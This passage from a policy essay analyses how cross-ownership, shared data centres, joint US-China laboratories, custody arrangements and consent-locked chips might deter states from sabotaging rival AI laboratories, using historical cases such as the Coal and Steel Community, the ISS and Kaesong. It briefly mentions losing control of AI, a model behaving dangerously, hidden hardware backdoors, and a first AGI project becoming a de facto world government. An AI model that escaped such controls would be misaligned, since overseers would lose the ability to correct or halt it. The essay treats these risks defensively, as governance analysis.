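The bans have removed little deterrence so far, because the stakes they affected were small. In the calculation above, a 10 per cent stake was worth $200 billion if the project succeeded. The investment Benchmark led in Manus totalled $75 million. Even Susquehanna's 15 per cent of ByteDance, probably one of the largest American holdings in a Chinese AI developer, would be worth about $50 billion at the $330 billion valuation ByteDance used in 2025. If sabotage of its AI models cut ByteDance's value by 5 per cent, Susquehanna would lose $2.5 billion. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, the US government would eventually lose $500 million in tax revenue, which is unlikely to decide whether it approves a sabotage operation.

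The greater loss is the chance to build larger stakes in private laboratories later. Listed shares are an imperfect replacement because many listed companies have large businesses outside AI. If AI models made up a tenth of Alibaba's value, an American investor would need $100 billion of its shares to have $10 billion at risk in its models. Shares in Zhipu or MiniMax would give a much more direct interest, but Americans still could not invest in a laboratory that stays private.

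Forced sales also weaken deterrence, but in a different way from the freezes of 2022. Until the sale, the owner has a reason to protect the company, because sabotage would lower the price. Afterwards, an owner that received a fair price has lost nothing, but it no longer has an investment to protect. If governments force such sales as AI becomes more powerful, owners will lose their financial reason for restraint when their governments are most afraid of falling behind.

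## Shared facilities between rivals

Rivals that cannot own each other's shares might still build and use a facility together. States sometimes do this when a project is too expensive for any one of them, as with the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). How far a shared data centre would deter AI rivals from attacking it depends on who can withdraw, whether either side could run it alone, what each side would lose by withdrawing, and whether the work has military value.

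### Coal and steel after 1950

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting all French and German coal and steel production under a common authority. Both countries needed coal and steel to make weapons. Schuman promised that pooling them would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". In 1951 the two countries signed a treaty with Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg to create the European Coal and Steel Community.

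The Community's executive, the High Authority, had nine members who could not take instructions from governments. It could tax coal and steel companies, lend them money, demand information from them and fine them. In a crisis it could also limit production, but only if ministers from the member states agreed. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, the High Authority asked to impose quotas and the ministers refused.

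The mines and steelworks stayed with their existing owners rather than passing to the Community, and they remained on the territory of the same governments. West Germany could have broken the treaty and used the Ruhr's steel for weapons, so war was still materially possible. But preparing for it in secret had become harder, because the High Authority collected production figures and could require companies to report large investments in advance.

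The European Coal and Steel Community treaty ran for fifty years and had no exit clause. If France had left, it would have lost secure access to German coal, which its steelworks needed. West Germany would have lost much of the trust it had regained since the war. The treaty had also helped it escape Allied controls on its heavy industry.

Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the Community contributed to peace. John Mearsheimer argued in *Back to the Future* (1990) that western Europe was peaceful because it faced a common Soviet threat and American forces protected it. Sebastian Rosato, in *Europe United* (2011), explains the Community itself as a response to Soviet power. The timing fits these accounts, since American troops were in West Germany before the Community existed. Without those troops, France would also have been less willing to let German industry recover.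 France and Germany remained close after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, which is evidence against these accounts, but American troops stayed too, so it is unknown whether the two countries would have remained close without them.

The Community probably made reconciliation easier, but the evidence does not show that it prevented a war. The United States and China have no common protector. The risk of losing control of AI might give them something like a common enemy, if both governments took it seriously.

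### The space station after 2022

The American and Russian segments of the International Space Station were designed to depend on each other. According to NASA, Russia provides the propulsion that keeps the station in orbit and moves it away from debris. The United States provides the gyroscopes that control its day-to-day orientation, solar panels that supplement the Russian segment's power, and satellites that carry the station's communications. Universe Today's *Wondering how Dependant ISS is on Russia?* quotes NASA's warning that the station "was not designed to be disassembled".

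After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of its space agency Roscosmos, asked who would save the International Space Station from an uncontrolled fall (AFP, 2022). A Russian state news agency released a video showing the Russian modules detaching from the station. That spring Rogozin said "the decision has already been made" to leave, and that Russia would give its partners the year's notice it owed them (KACU, 2022). In July his successor announced that Russia would leave after 2024. Within days, Russia was reportedly planning to stay until it had built its own station, some time after 2028 (Abbey, 2022).

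Russia had good reasons to stay. Vladimir Solovyov, the flight director for the Russian segment, said that if Russia stopped crewed flights for several years, it would struggle greatly to recover what it had achieved, according to BusinessWorld. CSIS's *Save the Last Dance for the International Space Station* adds that Russia had only recently installed a new module and had not yet earned much from it. The United States had no quick replacement for Russian propulsion. An American cargo craft was about to test raising the station's orbit, but it could not steer the station around debris, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA official says U.S.-Russian partnership continues on space station* (2022).

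The two agencies added a new tie during the war when they agreed in July 2022 to exchange seats, so that Americans fly on Russian spacecraft and Russians on American ones. If a fault grounds one country's spacecraft, the other's can still deliver crew trained to run each country's segment of the station. NASA extended the arrangement in November 2026 to keep the station operating safely, according to AiF's *«Роскосмос» и NASA продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026).

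The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Russia and the United States extended joint operations from 2028 to 2030 and planned how to wind the station down together. Air leaks on the ageing station have strained relations between their space agencies. The United States is becoming less dependent on Russia because American cargo craft have raised the station's orbit several times and NASA has hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will bring it down.

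The continued joint operation of the International Space Station during the war in Ukraine is strong evidence that mutual dependence can protect a shared facility even while one partner is arming the other's enemy. But that dependence did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and it did not always make Russia careful with the station. In November 2021 the Russian military destroyed an old satellite in a weapons test, and the debris forced the station's crew, including two Russians, to shelter in their spacecraft. Different people ran the test and the station, and an intelligence agency might likewise plan an attack without much regard for its own country's engineers at a shared data centre.

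The station has little military value, which makes it easier to share. Neither government could use it to win a war, so neither has much reason to seize it or fear the other's use of it.

### Kaesong

The Kaesong industrial complex opened in 2004, just north of the border between the two Koreas. South Korean companies supplied the factories, materials and electricity, and North Korea supplied the workers. By early 2016 about 120 companies employed some 54,000 North Koreans there, making goods such as clothing and kitchenware. The companies paid the wages to the North Korean state, which kept part of the money.

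Either government could stop work at the Kaesong industrial complex at once, and each did. In April 2013, North Korea withdrew its workers, angry about sanctions and American military exercises with the South. The complex reopened in September after both governments promised to keep it running regardless of relations between them. In February 2016, after a North Korean nuclear test and rocket launch, South Korea broke that promise and halted work, saying that the wages were paying for weapons. North Korea expelled the South Korean managers the next day and froze the companies' property. An official South Korean review later found that the government had lacked good evidence for its claim about the wages.

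By the South Korean government's figures, the North lost income of about $110 million a year, while the South's government and companies had invested roughly $850 million in the complex. The closure did not stop the North's weapons programme, and the North carried out another nuclear test that September. The closure also left South Korea with nothing more to withhold at Kaesong. In 2023 South Korea accused the North of running some of the factories without permission, which suggests that the North, which controlled the land and the workers, could run at least part of the complex without the South.

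On the tenth anniversary of the closure of the joint industrial park with North Korea, South Korea's Unification Ministry expressed deep regret and blamed governments of both left and right for failing to reopen it (Kim, 2026, *Seoul laments ‘self-inflicted’ closure of joint industrial park with North Korea*).

North and South Korea opened a liaison office in Kaesong in September 2018. North Korea blew it up in June 2020 to protest leaflets that defectors were sending across the border. In September 2026, a court in Seoul ordered the North to pay 44.6 billion won ($32.5 million). A South Korean ministry estimated that about three-quarters of the damage was to a support building next door, according to IANS's *Seoul court orders North Korea to pay South Korea 44.6 billion won* (2026). South Korea has no clear way to collect the money, according to ABC News' *South Korean court orders North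 Korea to pay $32.5 million* (2026).

The Kaesong complex does not seem to have protected other South Korean targets while it was running. It stayed open in 2010, when the North shelled a South Korean island and, according to an international investigation, sank a South Korean warship. In March 2013 a cyberattack wiped computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters, and South Korean investigators blamed the North. North Korea denied responsibility for both the sinking and the cyberattack. If the investigators were right, the North was willing to attack elsewhere in the South and expected to keep its income from Kaesong.

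The cases compare as follows on the four tests:

| | Coal and Steel Community | Space station | Kaesong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could withdraw | Nobody lawfully for 50 years | Any partner, with a year's notice | Either government, overnight in practice |
| Who could run it alone | Each state, for the plants on its own land | Neither, without new equipment | North Korea, in part |
| Main cost of withdrawal | Secure coal for France, regained trust for West Germany | Crewed flight for Russia, propulsion for the United States | Wages for the North, factories for the South |
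| Military value | High | Low | Low, apart from the wages |

### Data centres in the Gulf war

A data centre can also become a target in someone else's war. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Chan (2026) observes in *Iran’s revenge* that Amazon's guards, fences and cameras were meant to stop intruders, not missiles.

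In September Amazon said it still could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran claimed in July to have destroyed the hub with cruise missiles, but Geo News attributes the closures to the drones in March. Most customers of the Emirati sites recovered by using backups or copying their data to other regions. In Bahrain, Amazon could not recover data that existed nowhere else.

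Iran has threatened larger targets too. In April its armed forces released a video that marked the site of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing complex that American companies are helping to build near an air base used by American troops. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the Emirates will probably now spread the wider project, of which Stargate UAE is the first phase, across several locations and may put some of it underground. On 30 November Mohsen Rezaei, a senior Iranian official, threatened to attack American-linked data centres in the region if American strikes resumed, telling CNN that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*).

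Rezaei was treating the data centres as economic hostages, although Iran neither owned nor hosted them. Placing an asset abroad may therefore give a hostage to every hostile state within missile range.

Iran had no known stake in the buildings it struck, so these attacks do not show that shared facilities fail to deter sabotage. They are an example of how military use can expose a commercial site to attack. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*, though the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work.

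A Chinese tenant might have given Iran a reason to hesitate, since China has long bought most of Iran's oil exports. But the United Arab Emirates had agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips.

### A data centre shared by AI rivals

If American and Chinese developers each paid for half of a $40 billion data centre, the facility would be harder to keep going than the space station on all four tests.

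A tenant could withdraw quickly because its most valuable property, its models, can be copied over a network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills about 2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer in under half an hour. A government planning an attack could therefore save its models first, though it would have to abandon its chips.

The host could also run the centre alone. Whoever controls an AI chip can use it, so a government that seized the building would gain up to $20 billion of its rival's equipment. It would need electricity, cooling and spare parts, but not the rival's cooperation. North Korea was in a similar position at Kaesong, though the machines there were far less useful. The courts that protect leases among American AI companies could not protect a foreign tenant from the host government.

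One remedy would be to copy the station's mutual dependence by making the chips stop working unless both sides supplied a new code each week. A host that seized the centre would then lose the use of its own $20 billion share and would not gain the use of the other half. But each side could also halt the other's training run by withholding its code. If a single set of codes covered the whole site, a government that did this would stop its own work too, but one that was behind might accept that in order to stop its rival.

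How much losing the centre would hurt each side would depend on how many chips it had elsewhere. If the leader had a million chips in total, the laggard had 400,000, and each kept 100,000 at the shared site, destroying it would deprive the leader of 10 per cent of its computing power and the laggard of 25 per cent. The leader might gain on balance. To lose the same share as the laggard, it would have to keep 250,000 chips there. The shared site would also not protect either side's other chips, just as Kaesong did not protect South Korea's banks.

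The hardest problem with sharing a data centre is its military value. A steelworks takes months to switch to making weapons, so the High Authority's inspectors had some chance of noticing. An operator can switch a data centre from medical research to planning cyberattacks by loading a different program. The partners would need a way to check what the chips were doing without reading each other's models. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on such verification relatively suitable for rivals to do together, but they warn that a partner could hide backdoors in infrastructure that both helped to build.

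Moving the centre to a neutral country would keep either rival from controlling it, but the host could still seize it, and the Gulf attacks show that it would need air defences. Spreading the chips over several sites, as the Emirates plans to do, would make them harder to destroy. But this would protect the sharing arrangement only if both rivals had chips at every site, because an attacker could otherwise hit one rival's building and spare the other's.

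## Joint laboratories, global shareholding and stakes built to survive a crisis

Rivals that share a data centre can still train competing models in it. They would be more closely tied if they built one model together, or if one of them owned part of the company building it.

### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading developer from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI spending into the new laboratory so that it could hire the best researchers and assemble the world's largest stock of compute. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. The two countries would split the compute for running AI roughly equally, because the best model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies. Their earlier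 article, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), suggests having two chief executives, one from each country, and giving the two governments equal control and equal tax revenue.

The proposal relies on models costing almost nothing to copy. A leader could close the gap with its rival immediately by sharing its best model, and neither would have to give up the medical and economic benefits of AI, as they would under disarmament. But a promise to share isn't credible on its own, because the leader could share an inferior model and keep the better one. If the joint laboratory is always the best in the world, each government knows that its rival has nothing better.

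A joint laboratory offers a rival far more than dividends, and a rival that attacked it would damage its own best model. An equal share also barely meets the earlier threshold for deterring a state that counts each dollar its rival gains as a dollar lost, which no minority stake can do.

Either government could still cheat by copying the joint model and improving it in secret. One useful discovery would put the copy ahead, so pooling talent cannot by itself keep the joint laboratory in front. Goldstein and Salib reply that the most powerful systems will need computing on an industrial scale, which is hard to hide, and that the two governments would need to be open only about their best models. They cite New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia verified cuts in each other's nuclear weapons, but acknowledge that its inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.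 Their reply is convincing for a secret project that trains a model from scratch, but weaker for one that copies the joint model, because that project has to hide only the extra training.

The country in front may also see no reason to join. Goldstein and Salib compare the AI race to a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. Two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race, but a runner with half a mile left, whose opponent has ten miles to go, may sensibly keep running. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate that in October 2025 American AI computing power was equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and China's to 231,000. An equal split would require the United States to give China the equivalent of 424,000 H100s, even though it restricts Chinese access to such chips.

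Some researchers doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If so, China has less reason to sabotage American laboratories, and a merger is hardly needed. The paper adds that China may feel forced to race if the story becomes widely believed, which would be a reason to cooperate early.

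Official talks are far from a merger. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advise limiting a planned US–China dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices and excluding discussion of access to American models, which a joint laboratory would need from the start.

### Shares that anyone can buy

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) starts instead from existing companies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. One or more companies, probably American, would develop it under the host government's rules. Individuals, pension funds and foreign states, including rivals, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The host would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Anthropic's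 public offering in November 2026 brought the industry somewhat closer to this model.

Bostrom suggests several classes of share, with equal rights to profit but 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. Suppose a company has 900 shares with one vote and 100 with 1,000 votes. A rival state that bought 200 of the one-vote shares would receive 20 per cent of the profits but 0.2 per cent of the votes.

Bostrom expects the host to keep its promises mainly because breaking them would threaten powerful people at home. If American politicians and business leaders own shares in the company, they have a reason to resist confiscation. Foreign companies use the same method when they take on prominent local families as partners in countries with unreliable courts.

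Bostrom concedes that rival states might keep racing even if they were confident of being paid. The United States could share the profits while refusing to sell its most powerful AI abroad, and a dividend would not protect a rival from that AI. Even a 20 per cent stake would not satisfy a state that counted each dollar of American gain as a loss of more than 25 cents to itself.

Bostrom answers that the alternatives are worse. A secret government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would give rivals a stronger reason to race and no share of the gains. Owning shares might also persuade a rival to step back if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing would probably end in catastrophe. This is a good argument for preferring open shareholding to a closed national project, but it does not show that shareholding would prevent sabotage.

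*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) collects other criticisms, including that many countries do not protect investors reliably and that even the United States may be unable to make a credible promise to do so. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely the model is to be adopted, not whether it is desirable, and that demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the country. The bond argument is weakest for China, the investor that matters most here, because its reported holdings have fallen by more than half since 2013. Wei Dai objects to rewarding founders and early investors for work that made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom prefers moral blame to retroactive confiscation and would accept somewhat higher taxes on the winners.

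Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, and notes that investors could spread their money across all the likely winners. That would be prudent for investors but would weaken deterrence, because a state with shares in every laboratory would lose little if one failed. A single company with a monopoly would avoid this problem.

### Profits, access or equipment

A leader could also share the benefits of AI without selling any part of a company. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a Centre for the Governance of AI report, compares sharing profits, access to models, and resources such as chips and data. It deals mostly with poorer countries, but suggests that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might share some benefits with its competitors to reassure them.

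These benefits would deter sabotage to very different degrees:

| What the leader shares | What a rival loses by sabotaging the leader's laboratory | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | Its share of the lost profits | Yes, by stopping payment |
| Use of a model over the internet | The service, until the laboratory restores it | Yes, at once |
| A copy of the model | Only later versions | No |
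| Chips delivered to the rival | Only future deliveries | Not easily |

Profit sharing deters sabotage better than giving a rival a copy of the model or chips of its own, because the payments depend on the laboratory's continued success. A rival would feel safest with the model or chips, since the leader could not easily take them back, but it could then attack the laboratory and still keep them. To share profits, companies could pledge part of any windfall, as in the model of Bova and colleagues, or a public body could buy shares in AI companies and pass on the dividends.

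Making the leader pay is difficult. Dennis and colleagues point out that only 5 of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023. Companies may be no more reliable. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap to go to a non-profit, but dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025.

Iran's experience with the uranium-enrichment company Eurodif suggests that, after a political break, a foreign investor may find it easier to recover its money than to get the product it was promised. In the mid-1970s Iran lent France about $1 billion and took an indirect 10 per cent stake in the company, which entitled it to a tenth of the enriched uranium from a plant in southern France. After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new government pulled out and demanded its money back. The two countries settled the debt in 1991, but Iran never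 received any of the uranium.

Dennis and colleagues raise two further objections. A country that comes to depend on shared AI is worse off if it loses access, so the leader can coerce that country by threatening to cut it off. Sharing chips or technical knowledge could also help a laggard rejoin the race. They recommend monitoring how recipients use what they receive, and giving access through the company's own servers instead of handing over models. Both measures reduce the danger to the leader but increase the recipient's dependence on it. They call for ways to hold leaders to their commitments but do not design any.

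### Who should hold the shares

In 2022 Western governments could freeze Russia's reserves within days because companies subject to their laws held them. A rival that buys shares in an AI laboratory could try to avoid a similar freeze by keeping the shares with a custodian outside the laboratory's host country.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks founded in Basel in 1930, has some of the strongest protection of any custodian. A 1936 agreement makes deposits there immune from expropriation and seizure "in time of peace and in time of war". This protection has held against both creditors and governments. In 2010, Switzerland's highest court refused to let Argentina's creditors seize the Argentine central bank's deposits at the BIS. In 1940, after the Soviet Union occupied the Baltic states, the BIS refused to transfer their gold to the Soviet central bank.

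But immunity does not limit the custodian's own decisions. In March 1939 the BIS moved Czechoslovak gold to an account belonging to Germany's central bank, on an order that German occupiers had forced officials in Prague to send. In March 2022 the BIS suspended the Russian central bank's access to its services.

A bank in a third country is more exposed to pressure. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, $6 billion of Iran's oil money moved from South Korea to Qatar, where Iran could use it for humanitarian purchases. After Hamas attacked Israel the following month, American officials said they had agreed with Qatar not to let Iran spend it.

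Shares held abroad would also remain subject to the host country's law, because a share is an entry in the company's register and that law governs the register. No custodian in Basel could stop the US Congress from cancelling the shares or forbidding the laboratory to pay dividends on them. The host would therefore have to deposit something else that the custodian could give the owner if the host broke its promise. Iran and the United States agreed to a similar arrangement in 1981 to settle the crisis over American diplomats held hostage in Tehran. Iran put $1 billion into an account at a Dutch bank to pay American claims that a tribunal upheld, and agreed to top the account up whenever it fell below $500 million. It did so for about a decade, although the two governments remained enemies.

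A numerical example shows how much custody could matter. Suppose a state owns 10 per cent of a laboratory worth $1,000 billion, a stake worth $100 billion. An attack would cut the laboratory's value by 30 per cent, and investigators would have a one-in-five chance of identifying the attacker. The state might also lose its stake in an unrelated crisis, whether or not it attacked.

The custodian could be a bank in the host country, a bank in a third country, or an international body like the BIS. The international body would also hold a deposit from the host, and would take the stake away only if an independent panel found that the owner had committed sabotage. The probabilities in the first two rows are invented for illustration:

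| | Host-country bank | Third-country bank | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping the stake through an unrelated crisis | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of losing it if identified as the attacker | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Expected value without an attack | $50 billion | $70 billion | $90 billion |
| Expected value after an attack | $28 billion | $44.1 billion | $50.4 billion |
| **Expected loss from sabotage** | **$22 billion** | **$25.9 billion** | **$39.6 billion** |

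With a host-country bank, an attacker has shares worth $70 billion if it escapes detection and nothing if investigators identify it. The expected value is $56 billion, and the even chance of losing the stake in another crisis halves that to $28 billion. This is $22 billion less than the state could expect if it did not attack.

The international body deters best because it gives an owner that behaves the best chance of keeping its stake. A host-country bank would produce the same expected loss, $39.6 billion, if the owner trusted the host just as much. It would be a mistake to bar the body from ever taking the stake away, even after proven sabotage, because the expected loss would then drop to $27 billion.

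The expected loss also depends on the panel's standard of proof. If the panel took away the stake in only half the cases where investigators had correctly identified the owner, the expected loss would be $33.3 billion. A lower standard would deter more but would also make it easier for the host to win with a false accusation. Even an expected loss of $39.6 billion might not restrain a government that feared lasting military inferiority.

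### Keeping the owner exposed

Custody does not stop an owner from selling long before it attacks, as Russia did with most of its US Treasury bonds. Founders and early investors in a newly listed company often agree to a lock-up, which typically stops them from selling for 180 days. A government could plan sabotage over a much longer period, so a lock-up of that length would not be enough.

A better rule might require the owner to give two years' public notice of any sale and forbid it to bet against the shares in the meantime. The notice would also warn the host, though the warning would be as ambiguous as Russia's bond sales were. But many investment funds would pay less for shares they could not sell quickly.

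Small hidden attacks may barely move the share price, so the contract could make payouts fall automatically by more than the damage itself. Catastrophe bonds already work in a similar way. Investors in a $150 million bond covering Jamaica lost their whole investment after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, because the storm met conditions set in advance, and the money went to the Jamaican government. Nobody had to prove who or what was to blame for particular losses.

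For an AI stake, inspectors might check whether the laboratory had lost more than a tenth of its computing capacity for a month. Suppose the contract doubled the owner's loss in the example above, so that a 30 per cent fall in the laboratory's value cut the stake's value by 60 per cent. With the international body as custodian, the expected loss from sabotage would rise from $39.6 billion to $61.2 billion.

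The owner would also pay for accidents, so it would want a lower price for the shares or a larger dividend. The laboratory must not keep the money it saves, or it would have a reason to exaggerate the damage or neglect its own security. The contract could send the money to a charity or an international fund instead. These rules would still not cover an attack that made a model slightly worse without disabling any computers.

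### State owners and shares without votes

If private investors held the stake, the $39.6 billion loss would eventually cost their government only about $8 billion in lost tax revenue, at the 20 per cent rate used earlier. If a state investment fund or public pension fund held it, the government would be exposed to the whole loss. A pension fund would also give millions of savers an interest in the laboratory's safety.

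In the host country, by contrast, Bostrom's argument about confiscation favors having many private shareholders, because they can lobby and sue their own government. A stake built for deterrence might therefore combine state ownership on the rival's side with wide private ownership on the host's. But American reviewers are likely to be more suspicious of a Chinese state fund than of a private investor, so the state fund may be harder to get approved even though it would be the better deterrent.

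Non-voting shares would avoid the dangers of control that the Nexperia dispute illustrates. But Bostrom counts a say in how AI develops as one of the attractions of shareholding for rivals, and shareholders without votes cannot stop the company from issuing new shares that reduce the value of theirs.

Company law offers a partial solution. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, holders of one class of shares can generally vote on changes that would harm that class's special rights, even if they have no other votes. A company could give a rival its own class of shares, with a right to buy part of any new issue that could not be removed without the rival's consent. This would give the rival's investment some protection without giving the rival control over research.

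### Chips that need several parties' consent

A shared data centre whose chips need both sides' consent would require special hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used and can enforce rules. The chip's owner, a group of states, or anyone in between could set those rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the rules could change only if enough of the parties named in advance approved.

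Neither rival would trust security hardware built by the other. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest passing everything through two checking processors, one from each side, and shutting the device down if their outputs differ. The chip could also sit inside two enclosures, one within the other, each made by a different side. This duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. Each side could instead build the enclosures for the other's chips, but Aarne and Petrie would not extend this to the checking processors, because a hidden flaw could let the maker restrict its rival's computing.

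Inspectors would also have to check the finished chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one device in a thousand in great detail. Inspectors would then have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one compromised chip if an attacker slipped 1,000 into production, but only about a 10 per cent chance if it slipped in 100. Secretly training a large model would take many compromised chips, while stealing a model might take only one, so these inspections guard much better against secret training than against theft.

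Bostrom describes a simpler version, in which several countries hold cryptographic keys and a data centre keeps running only while enough of them send regular signals. If nine countries held keys and the centre needed four signals, any six could stop it by withholding theirs. If only the two rivals held keys, either could halt the centre alone if it needed both signals, and the host could keep it running alone if it needed one. The rivals would therefore have to rely on third countries, which might side with one of them.

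*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) described the sealed-chip hardware as still conceptual and in need of substantial development. A rival could not insist on it for chips already in use.

### Sites in several countries

Spreading a company's assets over several countries would make it harder for any one government to take everything. Bostrom suggests putting some data centres and intellectual property abroad. If the United States broke its promises, other governments could seize the equipment on their own territory.

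Abecassis and colleagues propose a laboratory owned by countries other than the United States and China. It would have only a few main sites, because researchers need to work together and concentrated compute performs slightly better. They also expect that withholding the technology from others would be harder for members with different interests, who would have to agree to do it, than for a single state.

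Adding sites protects the chips better than it protects the model. If five countries each held a fifth of the chips, a government that seized its local site would get only a fifth of the computing power. But each site that ran the model would normally hold a complete copy, so each additional host country would add another government that could take the model. Locked chips might reduce this risk if the model could run only on them.

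### What the safeguards would cost

Divided control makes emergencies harder to handle. If a joint laboratory found that its model was behaving dangerously, both sides would want to be able to stop it quickly. Letting either side halt the work alone would be safest then, but it would also let a government sabotage the project legally by inventing a danger. If both had to agree, a reluctant partner could keep a dangerous model running. An independent safety board could decide instead, provided both governments trusted it and it could act within hours.

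Working together also spreads know-how. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Microsoft Research Asia, whose first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between the two partners, because both need to keep up. Leaks to anyone else are harder to defend. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the uranium-enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded in the early 1970s. He took centrifuge designs home, used them in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

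The safeguards would be new targets. A hacker who disabled the key system could stop every data centre that depended on it without touching the buildings, and anyone who corrupted the custodian's records could make ownership of the whole stake uncertain. A third country excluded from the arrangement might have the strongest motive to attack. The operators could keep spare keys and several copies of the records, but each copy would also need protection.

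No contract can bind a host that becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI progress speeds up enough. Bostrom intends open shareholding mainly for the period before superintelligence and expects later institutions to replace it.

An owner that fears this outcome would want most of its money early, while it could still enforce the contract. But money already paid gives the owner no reason to protect the laboratory, because it would keep that money even if the laboratory were sabotaged. If the host paid $80 billion of a $100 billion stake in advance, only $20 billion would depend on the laboratory's success. If the host held the money back instead, the owner would be deterred only as long as it believed the host would pay.
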